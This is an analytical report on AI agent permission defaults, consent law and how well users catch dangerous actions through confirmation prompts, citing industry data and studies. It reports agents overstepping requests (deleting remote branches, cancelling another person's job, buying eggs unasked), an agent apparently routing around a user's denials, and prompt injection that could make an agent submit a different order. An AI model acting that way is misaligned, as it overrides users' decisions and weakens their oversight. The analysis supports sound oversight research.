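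Anthropic's figures for June 2026, when ask-first was still the default, are evidence against the claim that most people keep it. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had used bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Bypass mode was on from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

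These figures measure different things. The 62% includes any user who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command that runs tests, even if they answered every other prompt for a year. The 25% refers to sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it, and the other three quarters of sessions didn't start in bypass mode. Still, at most 38% of users had never used either of the ways to skip prompts that the 62% covers, so only a minority can have kept every shell prompt.

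The second premise depends on how people respond to the prompts they see. They approve nearly all of them, and in Anthropic's own experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous ones. If people do the same in ordinary work, an ask-first default gives much less protection than it must for the argument to hold, even to people who never change the setting.

The rules users set suggest that many don't know what they are giving up. Only 5% of users allowed every shell command, but another 43% had a rule allowing an interpreter such as Python, a program that runs whatever code it is given. A user may write that rule to stop questions about one harmless script, but it also lets an agent run a Python script that deletes a folder. Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything, and auto mode suspends them while it is on.

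The safety of a default therefore depends on the people who leave it as well as on those who stay. In an invented example, serious harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 sessions when a person answers prompts, in 2 when an automated reviewer checks the actions, and in 5 when nothing checks them. If a quarter of sessions switch from the ask-first default to no checks, the average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 per 1,000, the same as for an automated-review default that nobody leaves. If more than a quarter switch, the ask-first default leads to more harm on average, although it is still the safest mode for each person who stays in it.

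The real rates are unknown, and some bypass sessions may be quite safe. Anthropic recommends skipping permissions only in isolated environments, where an agent can damage little of value, and some developers presumably follow that advice. If most bypass sessions were isolated, the harm among users who leave the cautious default would be much lower than in the example, and that default would look better.

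The argument for caution is also stronger outside programming. Anthropic points out that the data in its announcement are specific to Claude Code, whose users are used to writing settings files. People who connect an assistant to their email are less likely to write rules for it. They may also see fewer prompts, since clearing an inbox and booking a car might need ten where a coding task needs a hundred, and so have less reason to leave a default that prompts them. The October change extended a default tested on programmers to these users.

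Automatic approval is the default in the newer side panel of Anthropic's Claude in Chrome browser extension. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* nevertheless advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or consider switching back to manual approval, when work involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. This is ordinary work for a personal assistant. The people who most need the advice will often not have read it, and they are also the most likely to keep the default.

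The guide also describes protections that apply in every mode. Claude must get explicit permission to grant authorizations or to enter potentially sensitive information into a website. It may not make purchases or permanently delete emails, even for a user who skips all approvals. Unlike an ask-first mode, these limits also protect users who leave the default. But they make the assistant less useful, because it could not buy the ride to the airport.

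### Whether leaving shows what users want

The same figures could also support the opposite conclusion, that people have shown by their behaviour that they don't want to be asked, and that a company that keeps asking is putting its own preferences above theirs. Users had a cautious default, but half of them wrote rules to avoid some of its prompts, and a quarter of sessions began with almost no checks.

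The figures are good evidence that many users found the prompts too burdensome, especially since people usually keep default settings. These users changed the default despite the recommendation it implied, and the option that starts Claude Code in bypass mode has "dangerously" in its name.

But users can dislike the prompts and still want a check on the agent. Until auto mode arrived in March 2026, a user who wanted to leave a long task running had few options between answering prompts and giving up protection. Someone who chose bypass mode then may well have preferred a check that didn't interrupt them. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do use control when the question seems worth answering.

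The figures also overstate how firmly people hold these preferences. A rule stays in the settings file until somebody removes it, so a hurried click in March still applies in June. The rule is in effect a new default, and users tend to leave it in place as they do other defaults. A user who allowed Python for one project may never have decided to allow it for the next.

For the same reason, high use of auto mode since August doesn't establish what users want. Unlike the ask-first mode, auto mode takes no effort to keep, and leaving it brings the prompts back. Anthropic also recommends it. Most people would probably stay in it even with only a mild preference for it, or none.

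Better evidence would come from a group like Johnson and Goldstein's third, who had to choose without a default. Claude Code could ask new users to pick a mode before their first session, with a plain description of what each one allows. Anthropic's one question to people with a saved default comes close, since they had to answer yes or no. However, it went only to people who had already changed their settings, and Anthropic had just recommended one of the answers.

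## Consent: when a user's yes counts as permission

To consent is to permit someone else to do something they would otherwise have no authority to do. An agent gets most of its authorization this way, when a user connects a mailbox, approves a plan or answers a prompt. But people also say yes without knowing what they are agreeing to, or because a product gives them no real alternative.

Article 4(11) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)* describes these elements as cumulative, so a yes that lacks any one of them isn't consent. Article 7, summarised in ISW Legal's *Conditions for consent*, also requires that consent be as easy to withdraw as to give.

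| Condition | What it requires | How a yes to an inbox assistant could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The person knows who will do what, and why | The user thinks "manage your mail" means sorting, but it includes sending |
| Specific | The yes covers a stated purpose | The user allows access for a trip, and the company also uses the mail to pick advertisements |
| Freely given | The person can refuse without being penalised | The app won't sort mail unless the user also agrees to unrelated uses of it |
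| Unambiguous | The person makes a statement or takes a clear action | The app ticked the box in advance |
| Revocable | Withdrawing is as easy as agreeing | Connecting takes one tap, and disconnecting takes a call to customer service |

The GDPR's conditions for valid consent are a useful test of whether a user's yes should count as permission for an agent to act. The GDPR covers the processing of personal data, though, so it doesn't determine whether an assistant may book a car. Even for data, consent is only one of several legal grounds, and Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) warns in *Conditions for Valid Consent* against treating it as the best or default choice.

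### Clicks, preferences and silence

A recorded click on "Allow" is only evidence of consent, because the person may have meant to close the window or may have stopped reading after thirty similar prompts. A user can also consent without clicking, for example by writing "yes, move the call to Thursday".

A preference is what the user would like, whether or not they have told anyone. If an assistant cancels an unused gym membership without asking, the user might be delighted, but the assistant has still acted without consent. People also consent to things they don't prefer, such as an expensive fare when no cheaper car is available.

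Failing to object isn't consent either. Helbing cites Recital 32 of the GDPR, under which silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, users who had never set a default got a notice. By the GDPR's standard, seeing the notice and continuing to work was not consent to auto mode, although a company can usually change a product setting without that kind of consent. An agent that writes "I'll send this at noon unless you stop me" also relies on silence. Unless the user agreed to that arrangement beforehand, their silence isn't permission, because they may not have seen the message.

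This standard still allows steps that a request covers but doesn't list, such as reading the airline's email to find the departure time. The user took a clear action by sending the request, and the only doubt is how far the request extends.

### Four hard examples

Before an assistant can clear an inbox, the user has to connect the mailbox. A screen lists what the assistant will be able to do, such as read, send and delete mail, and the user presses "Allow". This is a clear action, and the user can usually reverse it by disconnecting. But for consent to data processing to be valid, the European Commission also requires a specific purpose and a clear statement of all the reasons for the processing. The permission "Send email on your behalf" covers a resignation letter as well as a reply to the landlord. If the user can't allow reading but refuse sending, they have to accept everything or give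 up the assistant.

The user has therefore agreed that the assistant can send mail, but permission to send any particular message has to come from a later request. If the assistant sent a resignation letter the user didn't want, the company could not justify it by pointing to the connection screen. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, or CMA (2026), addressed such permissions in a November statement on the UK launch of Meta's personal agent Muse. It expects suppliers to explain the potential implications of different levels of access and autonomy, both at sign-up and during use. A mailbox connected for one trip may well stay connected months later, and the CMA also advises consumers to check whether a permission is for one task or ongoing.

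In the second example, the assistant asks to archive a newsletter halfway through the inbox run, and the user presses "Allow, and don't ask again". The user has now given two permissions. The first, to archive this newsletter, raises few doubts because they have seen it. The second lets the assistant archive other messages that they haven't seen, and they may not know whether it applies to this sender, to all newsletters or to everything the assistant wants to archive.

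Article 7 requires a request for consent to be clearly distinguishable from any other matters in the same written declaration. A button that combines permission for today with a rule for the future goes against that principle. Refusing the rule also means more interruptions, which puts some pressure on a user who wants the task finished. The user can create the rule with one press, but may have to search a settings page or file to remove it. The press is therefore good consent for this newsletter, and probably for similar ones in the same run, but poor evidence of what the user wants next month. A product could solve much of this by stating the rule's scope on the button and ending the permission when the task ends.

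A user's approval of a plan does not cover every change the agent might make to it. Suppose the user approved a plan to archive the newsletters, move the nine o'clock call to Thursday and book a car for up to $40, but the cheapest car costs $55. The agent should go back to the user, because the $40 limit may be why they approved the plan. It should also ask if a change affects who receives a message, what data the agent reads or whether anyone can undo the result. It does not need to ask before booking the car ahead of archiving the newsletters.

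The call is harder to judge. If the colleague is busy on Thursday, the agent might choose the following Monday. The user may have cared about Thursday, or may only have wanted to avoid a clash with the flight. In a plan written in ordinary prose, conditions and suggestions look the same. The agent could avoid the problem by proposing "Thursday, or early next week if Thursday is full", so that the user's yes covers both.

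In the last example, the agent booking the car reaches a cookie banner, then terms of service with an "I agree" box. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, concludes that existing cookie rules still apply when advertising systems use language models and agents, and that automation should help organisations pass on people's choices, including withdrawals of consent. A personal agent could pass on choices in the same way. If a user has told it to refuse optional cookies everywhere, its click on "reject" communicates the user's decision.

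An agent that presses "accept all" because it is the quickest way to the booking page isn't communicating a decision by the user. The website receives the same click whether or not the user made that decision, although it must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. Without an instruction from the user, the agent should refuse optional cookies, since refusing needs no consent and the user can accept them later. The agent can't refuse the terms of service and still book the ride, and those terms are a contract, which can bind people who have never read it.

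### Contracts that no person has read

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) provides rules for contracts that software makes. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act's term "electronic agent" covers any automated means of acting without a person's review, so both an AI assistant and a shop's checkout software qualify.

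Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. An individual can also form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the transaction. The drafters' commentary says that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. So when an assistant ticks "I agree" on a ride service's website, the user may well have a contract without having given informed consent to its terms. Other contract law determines what the terms are and whether a court will enforce them. The drafters' reasoning fits one of their examples, a computer programmed to reorder stock within set parameters, better than it fits an assistant that decides for itself to buy something.

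Section 10 gives people some protection against their own mistakes. Suppose a buyer types 10 instead of 1 on a ticket website that charges the card at once. The buyer can avoid the effect of the order if the website's software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also tell the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return or destroy what they received, and not have used or benefited from it. The Arizona Legislature enacted its version of the section as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*.

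A seller can't remove this right through its terms of service. It can avoid the problem by letting buyers correct the order, and the commentary suggests a confirmation screen that repeats the details. The law therefore gives sellers a reason to check with buyers before charging them.

This rule gives less protection to people who shop through an AI agent, because it covers an individual's error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. When Operator bought eggs for the journalist who had asked it only to find them, the error was his own agent's rather than his. The commentary calls a machine's mistake a system error and generally leaves it to the law of mistake. A confirmation screen might weaken the user's position, since the shop could argue that it offered a chance to correct the order and the agent clicked through. Section 10 doesn't specify whether a chance shown only to the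 buyer's software is enough.

### What regulators expected in 2026

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that a business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or provides the agent.

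That guidance concerns agents that businesses use with their customers. In its November statement, the CMA addressed agents that act for consumers. It expects suppliers to give users easy control over what an agent accesses and how independently it acts. The terms should not surprise users about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms for Muse after discussions with the CMA, which said the changes made them fairer.

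A bank that receives an instruction from an agent hasn't seen the conversation between the agent and the user. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published its expectations in November. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), firms should have a way to recognise that a customer is using an agent, and to find out what the customer has consented to and how far the agent's permission extends. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities this could create. A bank can learn little about agent identity, delegated authority or accountability from an ordinary card payment. The FCA is planning a framework that covers all three, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

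### Signed consent in Google's payment protocol

Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) so that shops and payment companies can check what a user has authorized. It has since donated the protocol to an industry standards body, the FIDO Alliance, and released version 0.2, which adds support for purchases made while the user is absent.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is based on mandates, which are signed digital records of the user's authorization. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant verifies it. The Payment Mandate covers paying for that order. The credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment, verifies this mandate, as do the merchant's payment processor and the card network, if there is one.

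In AP2, the shopping agent drafts both mandates, but the user approves them on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that must run on deterministic code with no language model. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Without such a screen, an agent that had followed a prompt injection could show the user one order and submit another.

When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant returns a signed record of it.
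2. The agent drafts the two mandates and ties them to that record with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that will no longer match if anyone alters the order.
3. The Trusted Surface shows the user the finished order and the payment, and the user approves and signs both.
4. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and gives the agent a payment credential.
5. The agent passes the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks that the order matches the one it created and starts the payment.
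6. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

The merchant therefore sees a signed approval of this particular order. It doesn't need to see the user's conversation with the agent.

If an agent is buying concert tickets that go on sale while the user is asleep, the user can't approve a finished order beforehand. Instead, the user signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain constraints on the purchase. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* gives allowed merchants and acceptable items as examples of these constraints. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent. AP2's recommended expiry time is the shortest that will let the agent finish the task.

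Once the tickets are on sale, the agent assembles the order and signs the final mandates with its own key. The merchant receives the signed order with the user's open mandate and must check the order against every relevant constraint. The credential provider does the same for the payment. The agent may reveal only the constraints that each of them needs for its check. It may not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. This rule is meant to stop the agent from using one permission for several purchases.

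A mandate is much more specific than the permission on a connection screen. If Operator and the shop had used AP2, the journalist would have had to sign a mandate before Operator could buy eggs. If he had signed an open mandate with a limit of $10, the companies checking it would have had to reject the order, which came to about $31.

The signature is weaker evidence that the user was informed, because a user can sign without reading. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show only what the user and the companies saw. AP2 also does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants. If a user asks for "decent seats, nothing silly", the agent might propose a limit of $300, and the user might approve it without having thought about a figure. The signed mandate could then make it harder for the user to dispute a $290 ticket.

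The signature may not come from the user, because AP2 also lets companies rely on a list of trusted agent providers, in which case the evidence is only as reliable as the provider. The payment specification relies on expiry to end a user's permission and sets out no procedure for withdrawing it earlier.

### Can anyone consent to an open-ended agent?

Software can check a purchase against a mandate because the purchase has a price, a seller and a list of items, but an instruction like "Look after my household bills" doesn't specify these details. Ashurst describes a CMA illustration in which a personal agent monitors prices, negotiates offers, switches providers and makes purchases. Someone who signs up for such an agent in January can't know which energy contract it will choose in June, or what it will disclose while negotiating. If informed consent requires knowing what one is agreeing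 to, this person's consent can't be fully informed.

More disclosure would help only up to a point, since even the developer can't list everything the agent might do. In its *Call for Input* (2026), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four UK regulators including the CMA and the FCA, asked for views on managing AI risks. According to the law firm Wiggin, the forum thinks that expecting consumers to manage these risks themselves is unlikely to be enough, given how complex, opaque and fast AI is. The forum also asks whether informed and meaningful consent is the right way to protect consumers.

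The usual reply is that people who appoint a human representative consent to that person using discretion, and that nobody could delegate anything if consent required foreseeing every action. Someone who hires a lawyer to negotiate the purchase of a house doesn't know what the lawyer will say in each call. But they know the lawyer's goal, the highest price they will pay and which decisions they have kept for themselves, and they have consented to the lawyer using discretion within those limits.

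This reply is right that a user needn't foresee each action, but the client also relies on things an AI agent may not provide. A lawyer owes the client a duty of loyalty, and can lose their licence for breaking it. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* explores agents that would put the user's interests above all others, and distinguishes this approach from purely commercial products. The client also has a fair idea of the mistakes a lawyer might make. An agent can make mistakes that few people would expect from a lawyer, such as forgetting the maximum price because the file has grown too long.

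Consent to an open-ended agent is most convincing when something outside the model enforces the limits and the user understands the worst that could happen within them. Suppose an assistant can label and archive mail but can't send or delete it, and can spend up to $50 from a prepaid card. A user who accepts that it might misfile every message and waste the $50 has given informed consent without predicting any of its actions. The worst outcome is much harder to foresee when the assistant has full access to the mailbox. Many services send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read the mail may be able to get into the user's other accounts, a risk few users will have considered when they press "Allow".

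A user might reasonably accept the risk of a very bad outcome if it were rare enough, as people do when they get into a car. But they would need to know roughly how rare it was, and the public incident records don't provide that rate.

### Other people's consent

A user can permit an assistant to read their mail, but can't consent on behalf of the people who wrote it. Under the GDPR, people consent to the processing of data about themselves, and an inbox also contains data about others, such as a landlord's bank details or perhaps a friend's account of a diagnosis. An assistant can still be lawful, because a company can have other legal grounds for processing that data. People have also long let secretaries read their mail.

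Senders' expectations still matter. A friend who writes to the user about a diagnosis expects the user to read it, and may not mind if an assistant files the message. The friend would have good reason to object if the assistant told a dinner host about the diagnosis to explain why the friend and the user couldn't come. The user's permission to read and answer mail doesn't settle whether the assistant may share someone else's secret. The user's consent also can't override the rules of the mail service or website that the assistant uses.

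When an agent's action commits another person, that person has to agree too. If the agent proposes a new time for a call with a colleague, the colleague can accept or refuse. If it moves the call and notifies the colleague, it treats their silence as agreement.

People may also decide differently if they know they are dealing with software. Ashurst reports that the CMA wants businesses that use AI agents to tell consumers so, especially if this might affect their decision to go ahead. The guidance doesn't cover a private person's AI assistant that phones a restaurant, but the person who answers has the same reason to want to know.

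## Confirmation prompts: what they catch and what they miss

A confirmation prompt lets the user stop a bad action before it happens, but only if they recognise that it is bad. They usually have to spot it in the middle of other work and among many harmless requests.

### What the user has to work out

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) shows a prompt from Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro has asked to run `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, and an automated safety check has flagged the command. The user can allow or deny it once, or create a rule that allows or denies it from then on.

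To answer well, the user needs to know that `cat` displays a file and that this file normally holds the keys to an Amazon cloud account. They also have to decide whether the task requires those keys. An agent correcting a spelling mistake on a web page doesn't need them, but one publishing the page might. Finally, the user has to judge whether they could undo the result. Reading the file changes nothing on the disk, but it puts the keys into the agent's context, and if they leak from there, the user will have to replace them.

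A short command can be as hard to judge as a long one. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code the script contains, even though it looks like a routine installation step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes the difficulty to prompts that display commands rather than their effects on files. Approving such prompts was a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it analyses, and switching prompts off was a factor in 80.

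Even a user who understands a command may not notice that it goes beyond what they asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. A confirmation prompt that gave only the job's number would not have shown the user whose job it was.

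Prompts from a personal assistant are often easier to judge than those from a coding agent. Most people can decide whether to book a $38 car for 6:45. But a prompt to move a nine o'clock call may not show that a colleague will get a notice about the change. Nearly all the evidence on how people answer agents' prompts comes from programmers, so it may understate how well people judge simple requests like the car booking.

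### What approval rates measure

When auto mode was new, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In August 2026 it reported 97%. Giri and Raina report a similar rate for Amazon's Kiro. Over one week of interactive command-line sessions, 15.8% of its tool calls led to a permission prompt, and people said yes to 97.1% of those prompts. That is 158 prompts and four or five refusals per thousand tool calls.

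Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That rate alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous actions. A user who reads every prompt and refuses only those ten approves 99%, and one who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A user who refuses 30 prompts at random approves 97%, but on average stops fewer than one of the ten dangerous actions.

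The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. It could come from tired users or from a newer model that made fewer bad requests.

The rate also depends on how often the product repeats a question. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) gives the example of a person who leaves one website after a security warning but visits another nine times despite its warning. If the browser remembers the exception, the person has ignored one of two warnings, or 50%. If it warns on every visit, the person has ignored nine of ten, or 90%. Similarly, a programmer who presses "don't ask again" for a test command adds one approval to the statistics, while one who allows the command each time may add forty.

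### One dangerous command among routine ones

To measure what people catch, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study concerned their answers to permission prompts.

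Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's automated reviewer. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the reviewer blocked 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
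| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The reviewer and testers together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check would have helped most.

People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't state how it chose when to show the planted prompt, so tiredness may not explain the whole fall. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall would reflect who was still answering.

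The 13.6% probably understates how often programmers catch such commands in their own projects, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Earlier studies of browser warnings had the same problem. In one that Akhawe and Felt review, 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. In another, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a banking site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. However, Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made some of them more careful.

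Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the experiment measures how people react to the first dangerous command after a run of harmless prompts. Someone who has just caught one may well read the next prompt more closely.

Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. It didn't publish the commands, so outsiders can't check whether they favoured the reviewer. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, the reviewer missed 17%, compared with 11% here. The comparison with people also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

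These limits make the exact figures doubtful, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would catch only 41%. Other results suggest that people can do considerably better than Anthropic's testers. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions that prompts showed them, so they stopped at least a third.

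Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense only if people review those changes much more carefully than the testers answered confirmation prompts.

### Warnings before agents

For decades, software designers have relied on people to read warnings. Until at least 2012, Android phones showed the permissions an app wanted just before installation, and users had to accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

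Felt and colleagues used a model in which a warning works only if people notice it, understand it, believe it, care about it and then act on it. A more conspicuous prompt may help a user notice a request to run `python3 setup.py`, but the user still won't know what is in the script.

The browser study by Akhawe and Felt had more encouraging results. They recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome in 2013. Users continued past only 7.2% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23.2% of Chrome's. But they continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity.

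These warnings differed in how often they were right. Nearly every malware warning concerned a dangerous site, while certificate warnings often resulted from a server operator's harmless mistake. People clicked through the most common certificate error more often and faster than the others, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. The warnings also differed in design, so their accuracy can't explain all of the difference in how people responded.

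An agent's prompts resemble the certificate warnings because most of them interrupt the user over something harmless. But both kinds of browser warning had the advantage that they included advice to turn back, which an ordinary permission prompt lacks.

Requiring more clicks may not make a prompt more effective. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users got past the warnings more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may make a single decision when they see a warning, so another click is unlikely to change their minds.

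Attention falls partly because of habituation, a weaker response to something people have seen before. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed this over a longer period in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), scanning the brains and tracking the eyes of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe the warnings were. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. The participants had no task of their own to finish, so impatience to get back to work can't explain the result.

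Half of the warnings changed their appearance each time, for example with a red background or a jiggling animation, and attention to these fell more slowly. Vance and colleagues then ran a three-week experiment on people's phones, where participants saw about five warnings a day while installing apps. They heeded fewer warnings over time, but the decline was much smaller for those that changed their appearance.

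An agent's prompt usually looks the same each time except for the command inside it, so people can easily overlook the command, the one part that matters. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, summarised by Vance and colleagues, people answered a rapid series of identical dialogs, and only 14% noticed immediately when the text changed. That is very close to the result for Anthropic's testers, but the tasks were too different for the match to mean much.

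Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. Varying the design of the prompts could slow it, but asking less often addresses more of the cause, since users get more used to saying yes with each harmless prompt.

### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. That may well be true, but the rates would differ even if users paid equal attention to both.

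A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it over any one of them. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, the chance of objecting to at least one of sixteen steps is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Real plans vary in length and their steps depend on each other, so this calculation doesn't explain the actual figure, but it shows that a gap of this size could arise without any extra scrutiny.

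Rejecting a plan also serves a different purpose from denying an action. It is an ordinary way to revise the plan, and it causes little disruption because the agent hasn't started the work, whereas denying an action holds up a task already under way. People who ask for a plan often do so because the task is large or unclear, which gives them more to disagree with.

Plans also show the problems users most often want to correct. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Asked why they had intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. A user can spot a misunderstood task in a plan but may not see it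 in a request to edit one file.

The high rejection rate therefore shows that people use plan approval to steer the agent, but not whether they would catch a dangerous step in a long plan they otherwise liked. Testing that would require planting such a step, as Anthropic did with single commands.

### What leads people to say yes

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests and then surveyed 115 more. The 107 who went on to the permission questions gave these answers, among others:

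| Response | Kind of request or condition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | A controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | Access with clear bounds | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | An action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
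| Would never grant | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Administrator ("root") access | 56.1% |

57% of respondents are also more likely to grant permission to a tool or company they trust. These criteria are sensible, and they suggest that practitioners know what a risky request looks like. They are also strict, as more than half of the respondents would refuse an inbox assistant the access it needs to do anything.

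Practitioners don't always read requests closely enough to apply the criteria, though. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. Many look at only one part, such as the file name. Most look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). This selective checking works only if the danger is visible at a glance.

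The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and the volunteers' own accounts may well overstate how carefully people read.

People who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the others, which was not a significant difference. Part of the reason may be that code stays on the screen as a list of changes that a person can examine and return to. When a person is asked to approve an action, it hasn't happened yet, so they have to predict its effects, which may never appear in the code.

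Respondents who knew about the dangers didn't report reviewing actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This association doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless. Some may instead rely on watching the agent and interrupting it, as 57% of the whole sample reported doing.

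Wu and colleagues point out that approving without close review isn't always a mistake, since the action may be familiar or carry little risk. But 21% of respondents often approved this way when an agent asked to read passwords, keys or other sensitive files, where doing so is harder to justify.

Better prompts might help with some of this. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether and how the user can reverse an action. Wu and colleagues propose a preview of the files and resources that an action will change. They leave open whether these previews would lead to better decisions or just make people more confident in the decisions they already make.

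### What a yes or no tells the agent

Some permission systems use past answers to predict what a user will allow. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. A third of their respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another often approves requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A system that learned from those approvals would keep allowing actions the user had barely considered.

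A record of approvals would be better evidence of what the user wants if it included the circumstances of each approval. An approval given after the user opened the details is stronger evidence than one given in half a second at the end of a long session. The value of asking again depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and whether the user would catch it.

Refusals are also ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees denied several requests while using Codex to fix a program. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. It may have found a harmless alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell.

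When one approach is blocked, agents are supposed to look for another, and users often want them to. But a user who chooses "Deny" may be rejecting either a particular action or everything the action was meant to achieve. Salerno and colleagues contrast forbidding an agent to read a file of passwords with forbidding any action that requires a password. A user who denies a $55 car to the airport may want a cheaper car, or may have decided to take the train.

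Kiro's prompt lets the user create a deny rule, which extends a refusal to later requests. But a rule against one command that opens a file may not stop a script from opening the same file, so the user would still need to restrict access to the file itself.

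## When to ask: weighing an interruption against an error

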